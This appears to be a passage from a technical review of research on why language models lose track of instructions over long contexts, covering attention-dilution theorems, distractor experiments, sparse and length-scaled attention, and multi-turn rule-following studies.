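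**The bound.** At layer 1 only the direct term is left, so the offset is at most a constant times $P/i$. At layer 2 the relay term averages $P/j$ over all positions up to $i$, which comes to roughly $P \ln i / i$. For a 30-token prompt and 1,000 tokens of continuation, that is about seven times the direct term, leaving the constants aside. Every further layer averages again and adds at most one more factor of $\ln i$. After $L$ layers

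$$\delta_L(t) \le C_L\,\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

For large $t$ this is of order $P(\log t)^{L-1}/t$. Any fixed power of $\log t$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the offset tends to zero. Xiang also solved a simplified model with perfectly even attention exactly and found the same logarithmic factors, which shows that they don't come from a loose proof.

The theorem that retention must weaken with length applies only to models with bounded attention scores. It does not cover methods that scale scores up as the context grows, because scaling removes the fixed ceiling on scores. Xiang expects models that use such methods to retain the prompt for longer. The theorem also excludes attention limited to a sliding window.

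### Why the bound has no force at practical lengths

The dilution lemma is informative only when its right-hand side is below 1, because a prompt's share of attention can never exceed 100%. The lemma still holds if the worst-case spread $2B$ is replaced by $\Delta$, the actual difference between the highest and lowest scores that a position assigns. Even then, it guarantees that the prompt's share is small only when the context is much longer than $P e^{\Delta}$.

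In an untrained Pythia-160m, Xiang measured a typical spread of about 2. Since $e^2$ is about 7.4, a 30-token prompt must start to lose influence after a few hundred tokens. After training, the median spread in layers 1 to 3 is 17 to 18, and $e^{17}$ is about 24 million. For the same prompt, $P e^{\Delta}$ is about 700 million tokens, hundreds of times longer than a million-token window. In deeper layers the spread is at least 69, so $e^{\Delta}$ is at least about $10^{30}$.

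The logarithms weaken the bound just as much. Pythia-160m has 12 layers, so the bound contains the factor $(12+\ln t)^{11}/t$. Even with $C_L$ and $P$ set to 1, this factor does not fall below 1 until $t$ reaches about $10^{19}$.

Trained models escape the bound for so long because a spread of 17 would let a model give a prompt token 24 million times the weight of the lowest-scoring token. A head that did so could pick the prompt out of an enormous amount of text. The spread doesn't show that any head does this, since the top score may belong to some other token and most of the text may score far above the minimum. An instruction's influence depends on its logit margin over competing tokens, and the theorem puts no useful limit on that margin at the lengths people use. At a million tokens, the prompt could therefore have kept all its influence or lost nearly all of it without contradicting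 the theorem.

### What the measurements found

Xiang therefore measured the offset directly in five small models: Pythia-160m, 410m and 1b, and Qwen2.5-0.5B and 1.5B. The main test used 400 pairs of prompts, mostly around 30 tokens long. Some pairs differed in one word, and others were paraphrases, translations into French or unrelated sentences. The same Wikipedia passage followed both prompts in a pair, running up to 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen.

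The offset shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where a larger $\alpha$ means faster shrinkage. The offset at 1,000 tokens is a quarter of what it was at 100 if $\alpha$ is 0.6, and a tenth if $\alpha$ is 1.

| Model | Untrained: first layer | Untrained: last layer measured | Trained: first layer | Trained: last layer measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
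| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Beyond the first layers, the exponents were mostly about 0.55 to 0.7 in trained models and 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained ones, so training speeds up the loss. In the deeper layers of the untrained Pythia-160m, nearly all the late offset came through relay, which barely decays with distance. Between training steps 128 and 512, relay began to leak and the exponents in those layers rose. Trained models also develop attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention weight but carry little information. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) connects these sinks with transformers' tendency to mix information too much as context grows. In Pythia-160m, the faster loss began before the sinks appeared, so the sinks can't have started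 it.

A bigger difference between two prompts gave a bigger offset at the start but hardly affected how fast the offset shrank. In the last layer measured of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.69 for a one-word change and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences. The kind of difference did affect the rate in trained models. In the same layer, the exponent was 0.59 for paraphrases and 0.65 for translations, so those offsets shrank more slowly. The variation in hidden states between different continuations stayed roughly constant, so the shrinking offset became harder to distinguish from it.

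If the offset kept shrinking with an exponent of 0.6 in longer texts, its size at a million tokens would be 1.6% of its size at 1,000. Nobody has measured this, and there is reason to doubt it. In the trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the shrinkage slowed between about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, to exponents of 0.23 to 0.57 depending on the layer. Xiang traced the slowdown in the first layer to attention that rises and falls around the expected trend as distance increases.

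A larger objection to treating these exponents as the rate at which an agent loses its instructions is that the continuations were Wikipedia passages unrelated to the prompts, so a good model should have ignored the prompt. An instruction about deleting email needs to affect the hidden state when the agent is about to delete something, not while it reads a newsletter. A model could show a tiny offset for 100,000 tokens and a large one at that moment, because the instruction's keys and values are still in the cache. Something similar must happen when GPT-6 Astra gets near-perfect retrieval scores at up to a million tokens, because it could not answer correctly if the relevant passage had no effect on its state when the question came.

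The measured models were also small, and the exponents came from models that weren't trained to follow instructions. Xiang notes that a model trained on dialogue might lose its prompt at a different rate. The results show that a prompt's background influence shrinks, but they don't show how well a current model can retrieve the prompt when it matters.

### Turning attention back to the prompt

If dilution causes the shrinkage, cancelling it should stop the shrinkage. Xiang tested this by adding

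$$\log\frac{q+1}{P}$$

to the scores of the prompt's tokens, where $q+1$ is the number of tokens that the current position can see. Adding $\log m$ to a score multiplies the token's weight by $m$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. If attention were even, a 30-token prompt in a context of 1,000 tokens would go from 3% of the attention to about half, and it would stay near half as the text grew.

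In the last measured layer of the untrained Pythia-160m, the exponent fell from 0.35 to 0.06, so the offset almost stopped shrinking. In the trained model, it fell from 0.65 to 0.25. Fitting a separate correction to each attention head brought it to about zero, but also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by at least 140%. That result is therefore weak evidence about how the intact model works. The uniform boost raised perplexity by 16%.

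As a control, Xiang gave the same boost to an equally long stretch at the start of the continuation. This lowered the exponent only to 0.53, with a 10% penalty. Most of the effect therefore comes from extra attention to the prompt rather than from disturbing the scores in general. The experiment also shows that the model could still read the prompt, because raising the scores brought back the prompt's influence without restoring its text or changing its stored entries at the first layer.

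The boost also changed behaviour. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it generate 2,048 tokens. At half strength, the boost raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

But the larger model began to echo the instruction, discussing it in the second half of 56% to 69% of its outputs, up from 19%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In a more natural test with 32 conversations of eight turns each, echoing stayed at its usual level in the later turns, and the gain in French was not statistically significant. More attention to an instruction can evidently help, but a constant boost did about as well as one of the same average strength that grew with length, as the dilution lemma suggests it should.

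### Distinct, but too close to matter

The two theorems are compatible. Injectivity requires the distance between two states to be above zero, and Xiang's bound requires it to approach zero as the text grows. The sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both requirements, since it falls below any positive number but never reaches zero. For a fixed window, there is some smallest distance between the states of different prompts, and that distance can shrink as the window gets longer without violating injectivity.

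Once the distance is small enough, rounding can erase it. The bf16 number format, which many language models use, has no values between 1 and about 1.008, so it stores both 1 and 1.003 as 1. Barbero, Banino and colleagues proved a result of this kind in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), before either of the other theorems. They compared a sequence with the same sequence plus a repeat of its last token. If information about position fades with distance, the final states of the two sequences grow arbitrarily close as the sequences lengthen. Once the difference between the states is below the precision of the number format, the model cannot respond to the two sequences differently.

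They also found that Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024, began to answer "one" at around 300 digits when asked for the last digit of a long row of ones ending in a zero. It did considerably better when the zero came first. Early tokens have more routes to the final state because every later position can pass on their information, as in Xiang's relay. An old model's failure on rows of digits is poor evidence about how current models handle instructions, but the theorem behind it does show that internal states can differ mathematically without being usably different in finite precision.

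Even without rounding, a small distance between two internal states has only a small effect on the output. Xiang proves that when two prompts precede the same text, their next-token probabilities differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. For example, an agent might delete an email with probability 95% when given no rule, and 94.9% when given a rule far back in its context. The two states are distinct, and an algorithm with perfect access to them might even reconstruct the rule, but the agent would still delete the email almost as often.

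In exact arithmetic, Nikolaou and colleagues are correct to conclude that if a method fails to find some part of the prompt in the hidden states, the information is still there. But injectivity only guarantees that different prompts produce different states. The difference may be too small for the model's later layers, or any other method, to use.

### Influence through the generated text

Xiang's theorem compares different prompts followed by the same text. In ordinary use, the model writes some of the text that follows the prompt, and the prompt affects what it writes. The prompt's influence can therefore remain in the generated text even if its direct effect on the hidden state has become negligible.

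Xiang tested whether a prompt's influence lasts by letting models write freely and training a simple classifier to tell from a short stretch of the output which of two prompts had produced it. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a change of one word, a paraphrase or a change of genre. It could still identify the prompt's language 81% of the time for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages are rough because the test used only three scenes per model. When the same text followed both prompts, however, the hidden-state offset for a change of language shrank nearly as fast as the offset for a change of one word. This suggests that the language persisted because each new sentence followed others in the same language, not because the hidden state retained the prompt.

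The theorem doesn't rule out a lasting direct influence either. It limits the effect on each token, but the limits add up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without bound. Many tiny effects could in principle accumulate over a long session, though Xiang has no evidence that they do.

Each sentence the model writes in French therefore reinforces the instruction to write in French. Obeying "Do not delete anything until I confirm" provides no such reinforcement, because an agent that sorts emails and leaves them in place produces much the same text whether it is following the rule or just hasn't deleted anything yet. Unless the agent keeps noting that it is waiting for confirmation, the rule can influence the next action only if the model attends to the original wording again.

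## Finding one instruction among many competing passages

To act on an instruction far back in its window, a model must give the instruction's tokens enough attention when they matter. That attention depends on the logit margin, which is how far the instruction's raw score exceeds that of the other text. Xiang's bound on a prompt's fading influence puts no useful limit on this margin at practical lengths. Other theorems and some retrieval experiments better indicate how large the margin must be and what happens when it is too small.

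### Why a fixed margin eventually fails

Suppose an instruction token scores $m$ higher than each of $N$ competitors, which all have the same score. Its share of attention is then

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + N e^{-m}}$$

Every competitor adds another $e^{-m}$ to the denominator, so with a fixed margin the share falls towards zero. Solving for the margin gives

$$m = \ln N + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The first term grows with the number of competitors. The second depends only on the desired share of attention. It is 0 for a share of half and about 2.2 for 90%.

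| Competitors | Share with a margin of 10 | Margin for a 50% share | Margin for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 6.9 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 13.8 | 16.0 |

If the instruction's token scores 10 higher than each competing token, it gets nearly all the attention among a thousand competitors but almost none among a million. The margin needed to keep the same share of attention grows slowly, by 6.9 for every thousandfold increase in competitors. If a million tokens each score 20 below the instruction, together they take about 0.2% of the attention.

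Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, extend this result to unequal scores. If a constant fraction of the tokens have scores within a fixed distance of the needed token's score, the needed token's share of attention must go to zero as the text grows. Text full of near-duplicates could easily meet this condition. In their tests, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters looked for one faulty entry in a log of bank transactions or one planted bug in a code repository. Accuracy dropped sharply as the log or code grew.

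Letting the models reason before answering helped on short inputs but barely on the longest. Bansal and colleagues point out that a reasoning token's attention output is a weighted average of the values in the window. If the needed token gets 1% of the weight, it makes up only 1% of that average. A model can copy a distant rule into its reasoning, but only after some step attends to the rule.

### The highest-scoring distractor

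Real competitors don't all have the same score. In the theorem of Ghaffari and colleagues, the scores of $N$ distractors are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, while the needed item's score can't exceed a ceiling $\gamma$. The theorem also assumes that a model which gives the item less than some share $\rho$ of its attention does no better than a base rate $a_0$, such as the accuracy of guessing. With ordinary softmax, expected accuracy then satisfies

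$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{N}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $x$.

If even one distractor scores above $\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, the needed item gets less than the share $\rho$, whatever the other distractors score. The expression in square brackets is the probability that one distractor stays below that level, so its $N$th power is the probability that all $N$ do. This probability goes to zero as $N$ grows.

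For example, let $\gamma = 4$, $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 1/2$ and $a_0 = 0$. The bound on accuracy is then 97% with 1,000 distractors and 4% with 100,000. To keep the bound from falling, the ceiling $\gamma$ has to rise roughly as fast as the highest distractor score, which is of order $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With $\sigma = 1$, this is 3.7 for 1,000 distractors and 5.3 for 1 million.

A score of that size is necessary but far from sufficient, because the proof ignores every distractor except the highest. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, count them all. When distractor scores $X$ are independent draws from one distribution, the sum of their exponentials comes close to $N$ times the average of $e^X$. To hold a share $a$, the needed token therefore has to score about

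$$s = \ln N + \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{X}] + \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

For a bell curve, the middle term is $\sigma^2/2$. With $\sigma = 1$ and a million distractors, the item needs a score of 14.3, not 5.3, to get half the attention. In the example with 1,000 distractors, the item scores at most 4 and gets at most about 3% of the attention. Under the theorem's assumptions, the model's accuracy would already have fallen to its base rate, although the bound still allows 97% accuracy.

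The two requirements are much closer when distractor scores vary more. With $\sigma = 5$ and a million distractors, both are about 26, because a few very high scores make up most of the sum. Xiang found that trained attention heads often have widely spread scores, so the highest distractor may well matter more in practice than the accumulation of low ones.

### How many distractors really compete

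Ghaffari and colleagues tested the predicted decline on GPT-4o. They placed one target fact among sentences from a novel, along with several decoys that stated different values in similar wording. The model found the right value in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten trials at each of the larger sizes (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). Every wrong answer was one of the decoy values, so the model confused similar sentences.

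The experiment only weakly supports the theorem. There were six errors in 40 trials, none of them in the shortest condition. If the true error rate were the same at every length, this would happen by chance about 15% of the time. Accuracy also stayed flat from 300 sentences on. The theorem's curve fits this plateau only with a base rate of 78%, much higher than guessing among several candidates would give.

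Length is a poor measure of the theorem's $N$. Ghaffari and colleagues define the effective distractor count as the number of distractors with a real chance of scoring near the needed item. A thousand sentences about the weather may add almost nothing to this count, while ten other instructions about email could add ten.

In one test, each context held 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and the model had to return one fact, such as the name of a character's castle. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors when the other records were unrelated or covered other facts from the same fictional world. When every record used the same sentence template for a different character, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. When the characters also shared a surname, Claude scored 100% and GPT-4.1 scored 98.3%, so more similar names did not make the task harder.

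Only Claude's drop on the shared template was statistically significant, and more than a third of its calls had failed for technical reasons. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, so its few wrong answers came after it had found the record.

Ghaffari and colleagues also tested how decoys affect the small open model Gemma-3-4B in a context of 50 distractors. Each decoy repeated the evidence sentence word for word with a different code, and nothing in the text marked one code as correct. A perfect reader could only have guessed, and would have been right 50%, 33% and 17% of the time with one, two and five decoys. The model's accuracy fell from 100% without decoys to 67% with one and 33% with two, and stayed at 13% or below from five on. With 15 trials per condition, the results with decoys are about what guessing would produce. Two contradictory rules, with no sign of which one applies,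 would create the same problem even for a reader with perfect memory.

### Filtering out distractors

If only the effective count matters, removing distractors should help. Suppose a filter reduces $N$ distractors to $K$ but loses the needed item with probability $\eta$, in which case the model falls back to its base rate. The bound becomes

$$A \le a_0 + (1-\eta)(1-a_0)\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma + \ln\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^{K}$$

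In the earlier example, cutting 100,000 distractors to 1,000 while losing the item 10% of the time raises the bound from 4% to 87%. The published version adds $\eta$ to the bound instead, which allows for the model answering correctly whenever the filter loses the item. This is a valid upper bound, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to a bad filter.

An experiment with GPT-4.1 shows the drawback clearly. Ghaffari and colleagues took 100 questions that each needed two paragraphs to answer, and padded the context with other paragraphs to between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens. Their filter kept the 16 paragraphs whose words best matched the question.

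Without the filter, accuracy stayed between 65% and 68% up to 32,000 tokens and fell to 57% at 512,000. With the filter, accuracy at 512,000 tokens was only 59%. The filter had kept both needed paragraphs for 79% of the questions. On those questions accuracy was 71%, compared with 59.5% for the same questions with the full text. When the filter could keep 192 paragraphs, it kept both needed ones for 93% of questions, and overall accuracy rose to 64%, 7 points higher than with the full text (95% confidence interval 0 to 14).

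A filter that matches words could drop a standing instruction just when the agent needs it. Unlike a question about a castle, which mentions the castle, a request may share no words with the instruction that applies to it. For example, "Clean up the inbox" has no word in common with "Ask me before deleting anything".

### The first few distractors do most of the damage

Filtering out most of the distractors may still help little. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave models a question and one passage containing the answer, then filled the rest of a fixed-length context with distractors. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that did not contain the answer. The rest were either a repeated filler sentence or random Wikipedia passages. All the distractors had similar lengths, so they could vary the share of hard ones without changing the length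 of the context.

They measured how much of the total loss in accuracy came from the first 10% of hard distractors:

$$\text{drop ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy}(0\%) - \text{accuracy}(10\%)}{\text{accuracy}(0\%) - \text{accuracy}(100\%)}$$

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at 128,000 tokens, on questions from the Natural Questions dataset with repeated filler, the first tenth of the hard distractors caused 58% of the damage, a ratio of 0.58. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the ratio would be 0.10. The ratio varied with model, dataset and length, and was sometimes negative, but most values were well above 0.10.

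Softmax offers an explanation. Let $p$ be the hard share of $T$ distractor tokens, and let the needed passage have a margin of $m_e$ over easy tokens and a smaller margin $m_h$ over hard ones. Its share of attention is

$$a(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,T e^{-m_e} + p\,T e^{-m_h} + c}$$

where $c$ is the contribution of other tokens, such as the question. The denominator grows in a straight line as $p$ increases, so its reciprocal falls steeply at first and then levels off. Mathematicians call such a curve convex.

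Gao and colleagues measured these margins in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 1–2% of attention heads that scored the needed passage highest. The margin was about 7 to 10 over easy distractors and 2 to 3 over hard ones, and the two margins differed by 5.83 on average. Since $e^{5.83}$ is about 340, one hard token adds as much to the softmax denominator as 340 easy ones. If distractors make up nearly all of the denominator, replacing 1% of the easy ones with hard ones leaves the needed passage with 23% of its original attention, and replacing 10% leaves it with 3%.

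By this calculation, the first tenth of the hard distractors should cause about 97% of the total loss of attention. Accuracy falls much more gradually than that, even in the example with a drop ratio of 0.58. Convexity therefore correctly describes the shape of the decline, but a model's accuracy does not simply follow the attention in these heads.

#### What filtering recovers

The same researchers then shortened contexts of 131,000 tokens in steps to 27,000 by removing distractors. In one series they removed hard distractors from a context that started with 80% of them, and in the other they removed random passages from a context that started with 80% of those. Accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series until the context was down to 47,000 tokens. Between 47,000 and 27,000 tokens, accuracy rose more in the series that removed hard distractors, as their share of the context fell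 from 44% to 3%.

A third experiment shortened the context while keeping the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%. The three curves largely overlapped. Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary filtering helps mostly by shortening the context, and that removing hard distractors has a separate effect only when almost none are left.

This is a problem for the softmax explanation. About 26,000 tokens of hard distractors stayed in the context throughout the series that removed random passages. If each random token draws as little attention as an easy one, removing the random passages should barely have changed the attention on the needed passage, yet accuracy rose. Random Wikipedia passages may compete more than the repeated filler for which the researchers measured the margins. If they don't, length must reduce accuracy in some way that the formula leaves out. The result also means that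 the gain from filtering in GPT-4.1 can't be attributed to less competition alone, because the filter also shortened the context.

### Attention that gives low scores no weight

The argument that retention must weaken relies on softmax giving every token some weight. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace it with a function called $\alpha$-entmax:

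$$a_i = \big[(\alpha-1)s_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The plus sign means negative values become zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights add up to one. Tokens below the threshold get no attention. The function approaches softmax as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

Suppose $k$ relevant tokens have one score and all other tokens have a lower one. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that if the gap is at least

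$$\frac{k^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

each relevant token gets a weight of $1/k$ and the rest get zero. The length of the text does not appear in this condition. With $\alpha = 1.5$ and one relevant token, a gap of 2 is enough for all the attention, whether there are a thousand competitors or a million. Softmax needs a margin of 13.8 to give the token even half of it among a million.

The guarantee assumes that every distractor scores below the relevant token by at least the gap. With bell-curve scores and $\sigma = 1$, the highest of a million distractors scores about 5, so the relevant token must score about 7. That is half the score softmax requires, but it still rises with the number of distractors. Sparse attention removes the accumulated weight of low-scoring text, but a single distractor can still score high. It also adds a risk, because an instruction that scores below the threshold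 gets exactly zero weight in that head, whereas softmax would give it a little.

### Scores that grow with the text

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, keeps softmax but multiplies every score by $s \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in view and $s$ is a number that each head learns. A competitor whose original score is $g$ below the top score then has a relative weight of $n^{-sg}$. Together, $n$ such competitors have a relative weight of $n^{1-sg}$, which shrinks as the text grows if $g$ is larger than $1/s$.

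In one of Nakanishi's illustrations, $s$ is 0.43, so the gap has to exceed about 2.3. With a gap of 3, the top token would get 88% of the attention among a thousand competitors and 98% among a million. With a gap of 2, its share would fall from 28% to 13% over the same increase in competitors. The method therefore increases the margin automatically, as long as the instruction already leads by enough. If a distractor scores higher than the instruction, the multiplier increases the distractor's lead instead.

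Nakanishi trained models of 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. The models with the scaling found key information reasonably well in texts about ten times as long. Vasylenko and colleagues compared scaling with $\alpha$-entmax, and also combined them by letting each head learn how its scores should change with length before applying $\alpha$-entmax. The recall task used small models trained on 64-token sequences, and the needle tests used models of 420 million parameters trained on 2,048-token sequences.

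| Attention function | Recall task, 65,000 tokens | Simple needle test, 16,000 tokens | Harder needle test, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Softmax scaled with length | 26.7% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
| $\alpha$-entmax | 9.3% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| $\alpha$-entmax with learned scaling | 95.3% | 97.4% | 25.4% |

Plain $\alpha$-entmax did little better than softmax at these lengths, despite its guarantee. Vasylenko and colleagues expect this with a fixed setting, because the range of scores widens as the context grows, which makes attention too narrow. Learned scaling helped a lot, but on the harder needle test even the best model failed in three out of four trials at four times its training length.

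Other tests of length scaling gave conflicting results. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) reports that length scaling helped with almost every tested method of encoding token positions. In *Softpick* (2025), it raised accuracy in finding a hidden passkey from 73% to 87% at one length, but lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55% at the next. With or without length scaling, the models scored zero just beyond the length they were trained on. All the models in these tests were small, and none of the tests measured whether a model would keep following an instruction.

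### How fast the scores should grow

Theorists have also disagreed about how fast the multiplier should grow. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, prove for a simplified model that it should grow like $\log n$. If it grows much more slowly, all tokens end up pointing in the same direction, and if it grows much faster, each token attends only to itself and no information passes between them. Analyses that assume normally distributed scores point to $\sqrt{\log n}$ instead, and the multiplier in YaRN, a widely used method for extending context windows, in effect grows like $(\log n)^2$.

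Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting close competitors. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens within a distance $t$ of the highest score, including the top token itself. The critical multiplier is the largest value of

$$\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

over all positive distances $t$. If the multiplier is far below this value, the top token does not separate from its nearest rivals. If it is far above, nearly all attention goes to one token. When all $n$ tokens except the top one sit at the same distance $g$, the formula gives $\ln n / g$, which is the logarithmic growth in the first table. Other arrangements of scores give other rates. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the keys closest to the query determine the critical scale.

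Experiments don't favour a single rate either. Hayase and Karakida found that Qwen-7B-Chat predicted long texts best when the multiplier grew like $\log n$ raised to a power between 2 and 2.5. In a GPT model with 124 million parameters that learned its own multipliers, the best-fitting power was between 0.4 and 0.5. A developer therefore can't determine the right multiplier from the context length alone.

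Sharpening a trained model's attention can also reduce its accuracy. Gao and colleagues raised all of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's attention scores by about 11%, which should have favoured the top-scoring passage. Accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors, probably because the rest of the network had learned to work with the original scores.

### What one attention head leaves out

The margin theorems here all describe a single attention operation. A language model has many heads in each of dozens of layers, and an instruction can influence the output through any of them. An early layer can also change how a later one distributes attention, for example by adding information to a token's hidden state that marks it as part of a rule. A low share of attention in one head therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost the instruction.

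But extra heads don't necessarily solve the problem. *DySCO* (2026) tracked the heads that specialise in retrieval while Qwen3-8B traced a path through a list of connections. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy on single steps fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5%, but the share of attention it received fell in all heads. So the model could still roughly locate the correct connection but gave it too little weight. In a list of a thousand items, an item in the top 5% can also have up to 49 others ranked above it.

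The theorems also take the margin as given, but training can enlarge it. Bansal and colleagues did this separately for each input, keeping the stored keys and values and adjusting only the parameters that produce queries. They used 32 short training steps on passages from the context, which raised Qwen3-4B's average score by 12.6 points on one set of long-context tasks and 14.1 on another. They prove that a small step directly targeting the needed token increases its margin. The actual procedure trains on random passages without identifying that token, so the evidence that it works is experimental.

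Real scores are not independent either. Passages that share a template tend to get similar scores, which makes an extremely high score less likely than if the scores were independent. But their weights still add up in the denominator. Ghaffari and colleagues compared their formula with how two small open models divided attention among up to 100 distractor sentences. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the highest values came within 7% of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. In Gemma-3-4B, the highest value with 50 sentences was 4.2, while the formula gives 2.8. The formula is a useful rough scale, but it can't be used to set a safe limit on context length.

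GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect retrieval at up to a million tokens rules out one pessimistic reading of the theorems, in which every added token competes with the answer on nearly equal terms. If that were so, the model would be close to guessing. But in that eight-item test, the answer has only seven close competitors, and the rest of the text is easier to tell apart from it. An agent that has read thousands of emails, many containing requests, may face far more close competitors when it needs to recall the one instruction its user gave it.

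## Whether instructions that stay visible are still followed

A model that can find a passage when asked may still neglect an instruction that nobody mentions again. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues found that chatbots drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suggested that attention to the system prompt was fading. Results vary widely in newer experiments that leave the instruction in the window, from no decline over hundreds of turns to models breaking a rule most of the time within twenty.

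### Facts kept through 200 noisy turns

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model 12 facts and rules at the start of a conversation, such as a project's code name and "Never reveal the secret key". Every later user message contained 400 to 800 words of distracting text, some of which contradicted the facts. The model then had to summarise the session or answer a question that depended on the facts. The DeepSeek model still had all 12 right after 200 turns, and GPT-4o still had all 12 right after 142, when the researchers ran out of time. When a message tried to rename the project, GPT-4o pointed out the original name and asked for clarification.

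This is good evidence that noise does not make a model steadily lose the information in its window. But the test made retention easy, because the model was asked for the facts again at every turn and never had to recall a rule unprompted. GPT-4o often repeated the facts word for word in its summaries, so by the end the window held many recent copies.

DeepSeek may have needed such copies. At 400 to 800 words a turn, 200 turns come to roughly 105,000 to 210,000 tokens, before counting the model's replies. Ma and Liu assumed that DeepSeek's window was large enough to hold the whole conversation, but if it held 128,000 tokens, as DeepSeek-V3.1's does, the original facts may have dropped out, leaving the model to work from its own summaries.

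The same researchers also found that models failed to follow instructions in the message they were answering, so these failures had nothing to do with memory. When they asked GPT-4o for a 1,000-word essay, it wrote 326 words, and when they asked for at least eight challenges in AI alignment, they got five.

### Eight formatting rules in a debugging session

In the debugging session described earlier, Gamage tested whether models still follow eight rules that nobody repeated after turn 2. The incident report that tests this comes at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25. Three of the rules are requirements, such as beginning every response with "STATUS:", and the other five are prohibitions. The study ran 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers, divided among three arms. One has only the three basic tools, another adds 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools, and the third instead adds 20 descriptions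 with neutral content.

These are the compliance rates for Mistral Large 3 with only the basic tools, from 30 runs per turn:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
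| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage's results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. Only the bans on bullet points and code blocks clearly decayed, and two of the other bans hardly changed. Requirements can also fail. Qwen 3.5 added the required audit marker in only 17% to 47% of runs, depending on the turn and the experimental arm.

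Compliance also varied widely between models. Gemma 4 31B used bullet points in two of 363 trials and broke no other rule. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial, even at turn 5, so long sessions don't explain its failures. With the basic tools, GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend, breaking a rule in 10% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 20 and 3% at turn 25.

The statistics are weaker than they look because all 30 trials follow the same script, with the model's randomness setting at zero. The trials are closer to one conversation repeated 30 times than to 30 different conversations. They show that Mistral reliably fails in this session, but are much weaker evidence about other sessions.

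#### Rules that reinforce themselves

Each time an agent writes a required string, it can reinforce the instruction to write it, much as each sentence written in French reinforces an instruction to write in French. By turn 25, a compliant agent has written "STATUS:" more than 20 times. Replies without bullet points contain no similar reminder of the ban on them, and each reply that does contain bullets is an example of breaking the rule. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from fading attention to the policy.

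Gamage argues that reinforcement can't be the whole explanation, since some requirements were unstable early on even though they had the same chance to be reinforced. But reinforcement would produce early instability, because the examples take time to build up. With the basic tools, Nemotron Super 120B began its report with "STATUS:" in 57% of runs at turn 5 and in all of them from turn 10 on. Its compliance with the incident-number rule rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25. If a growing context simply weakened every instruction, both figures should have fallen.

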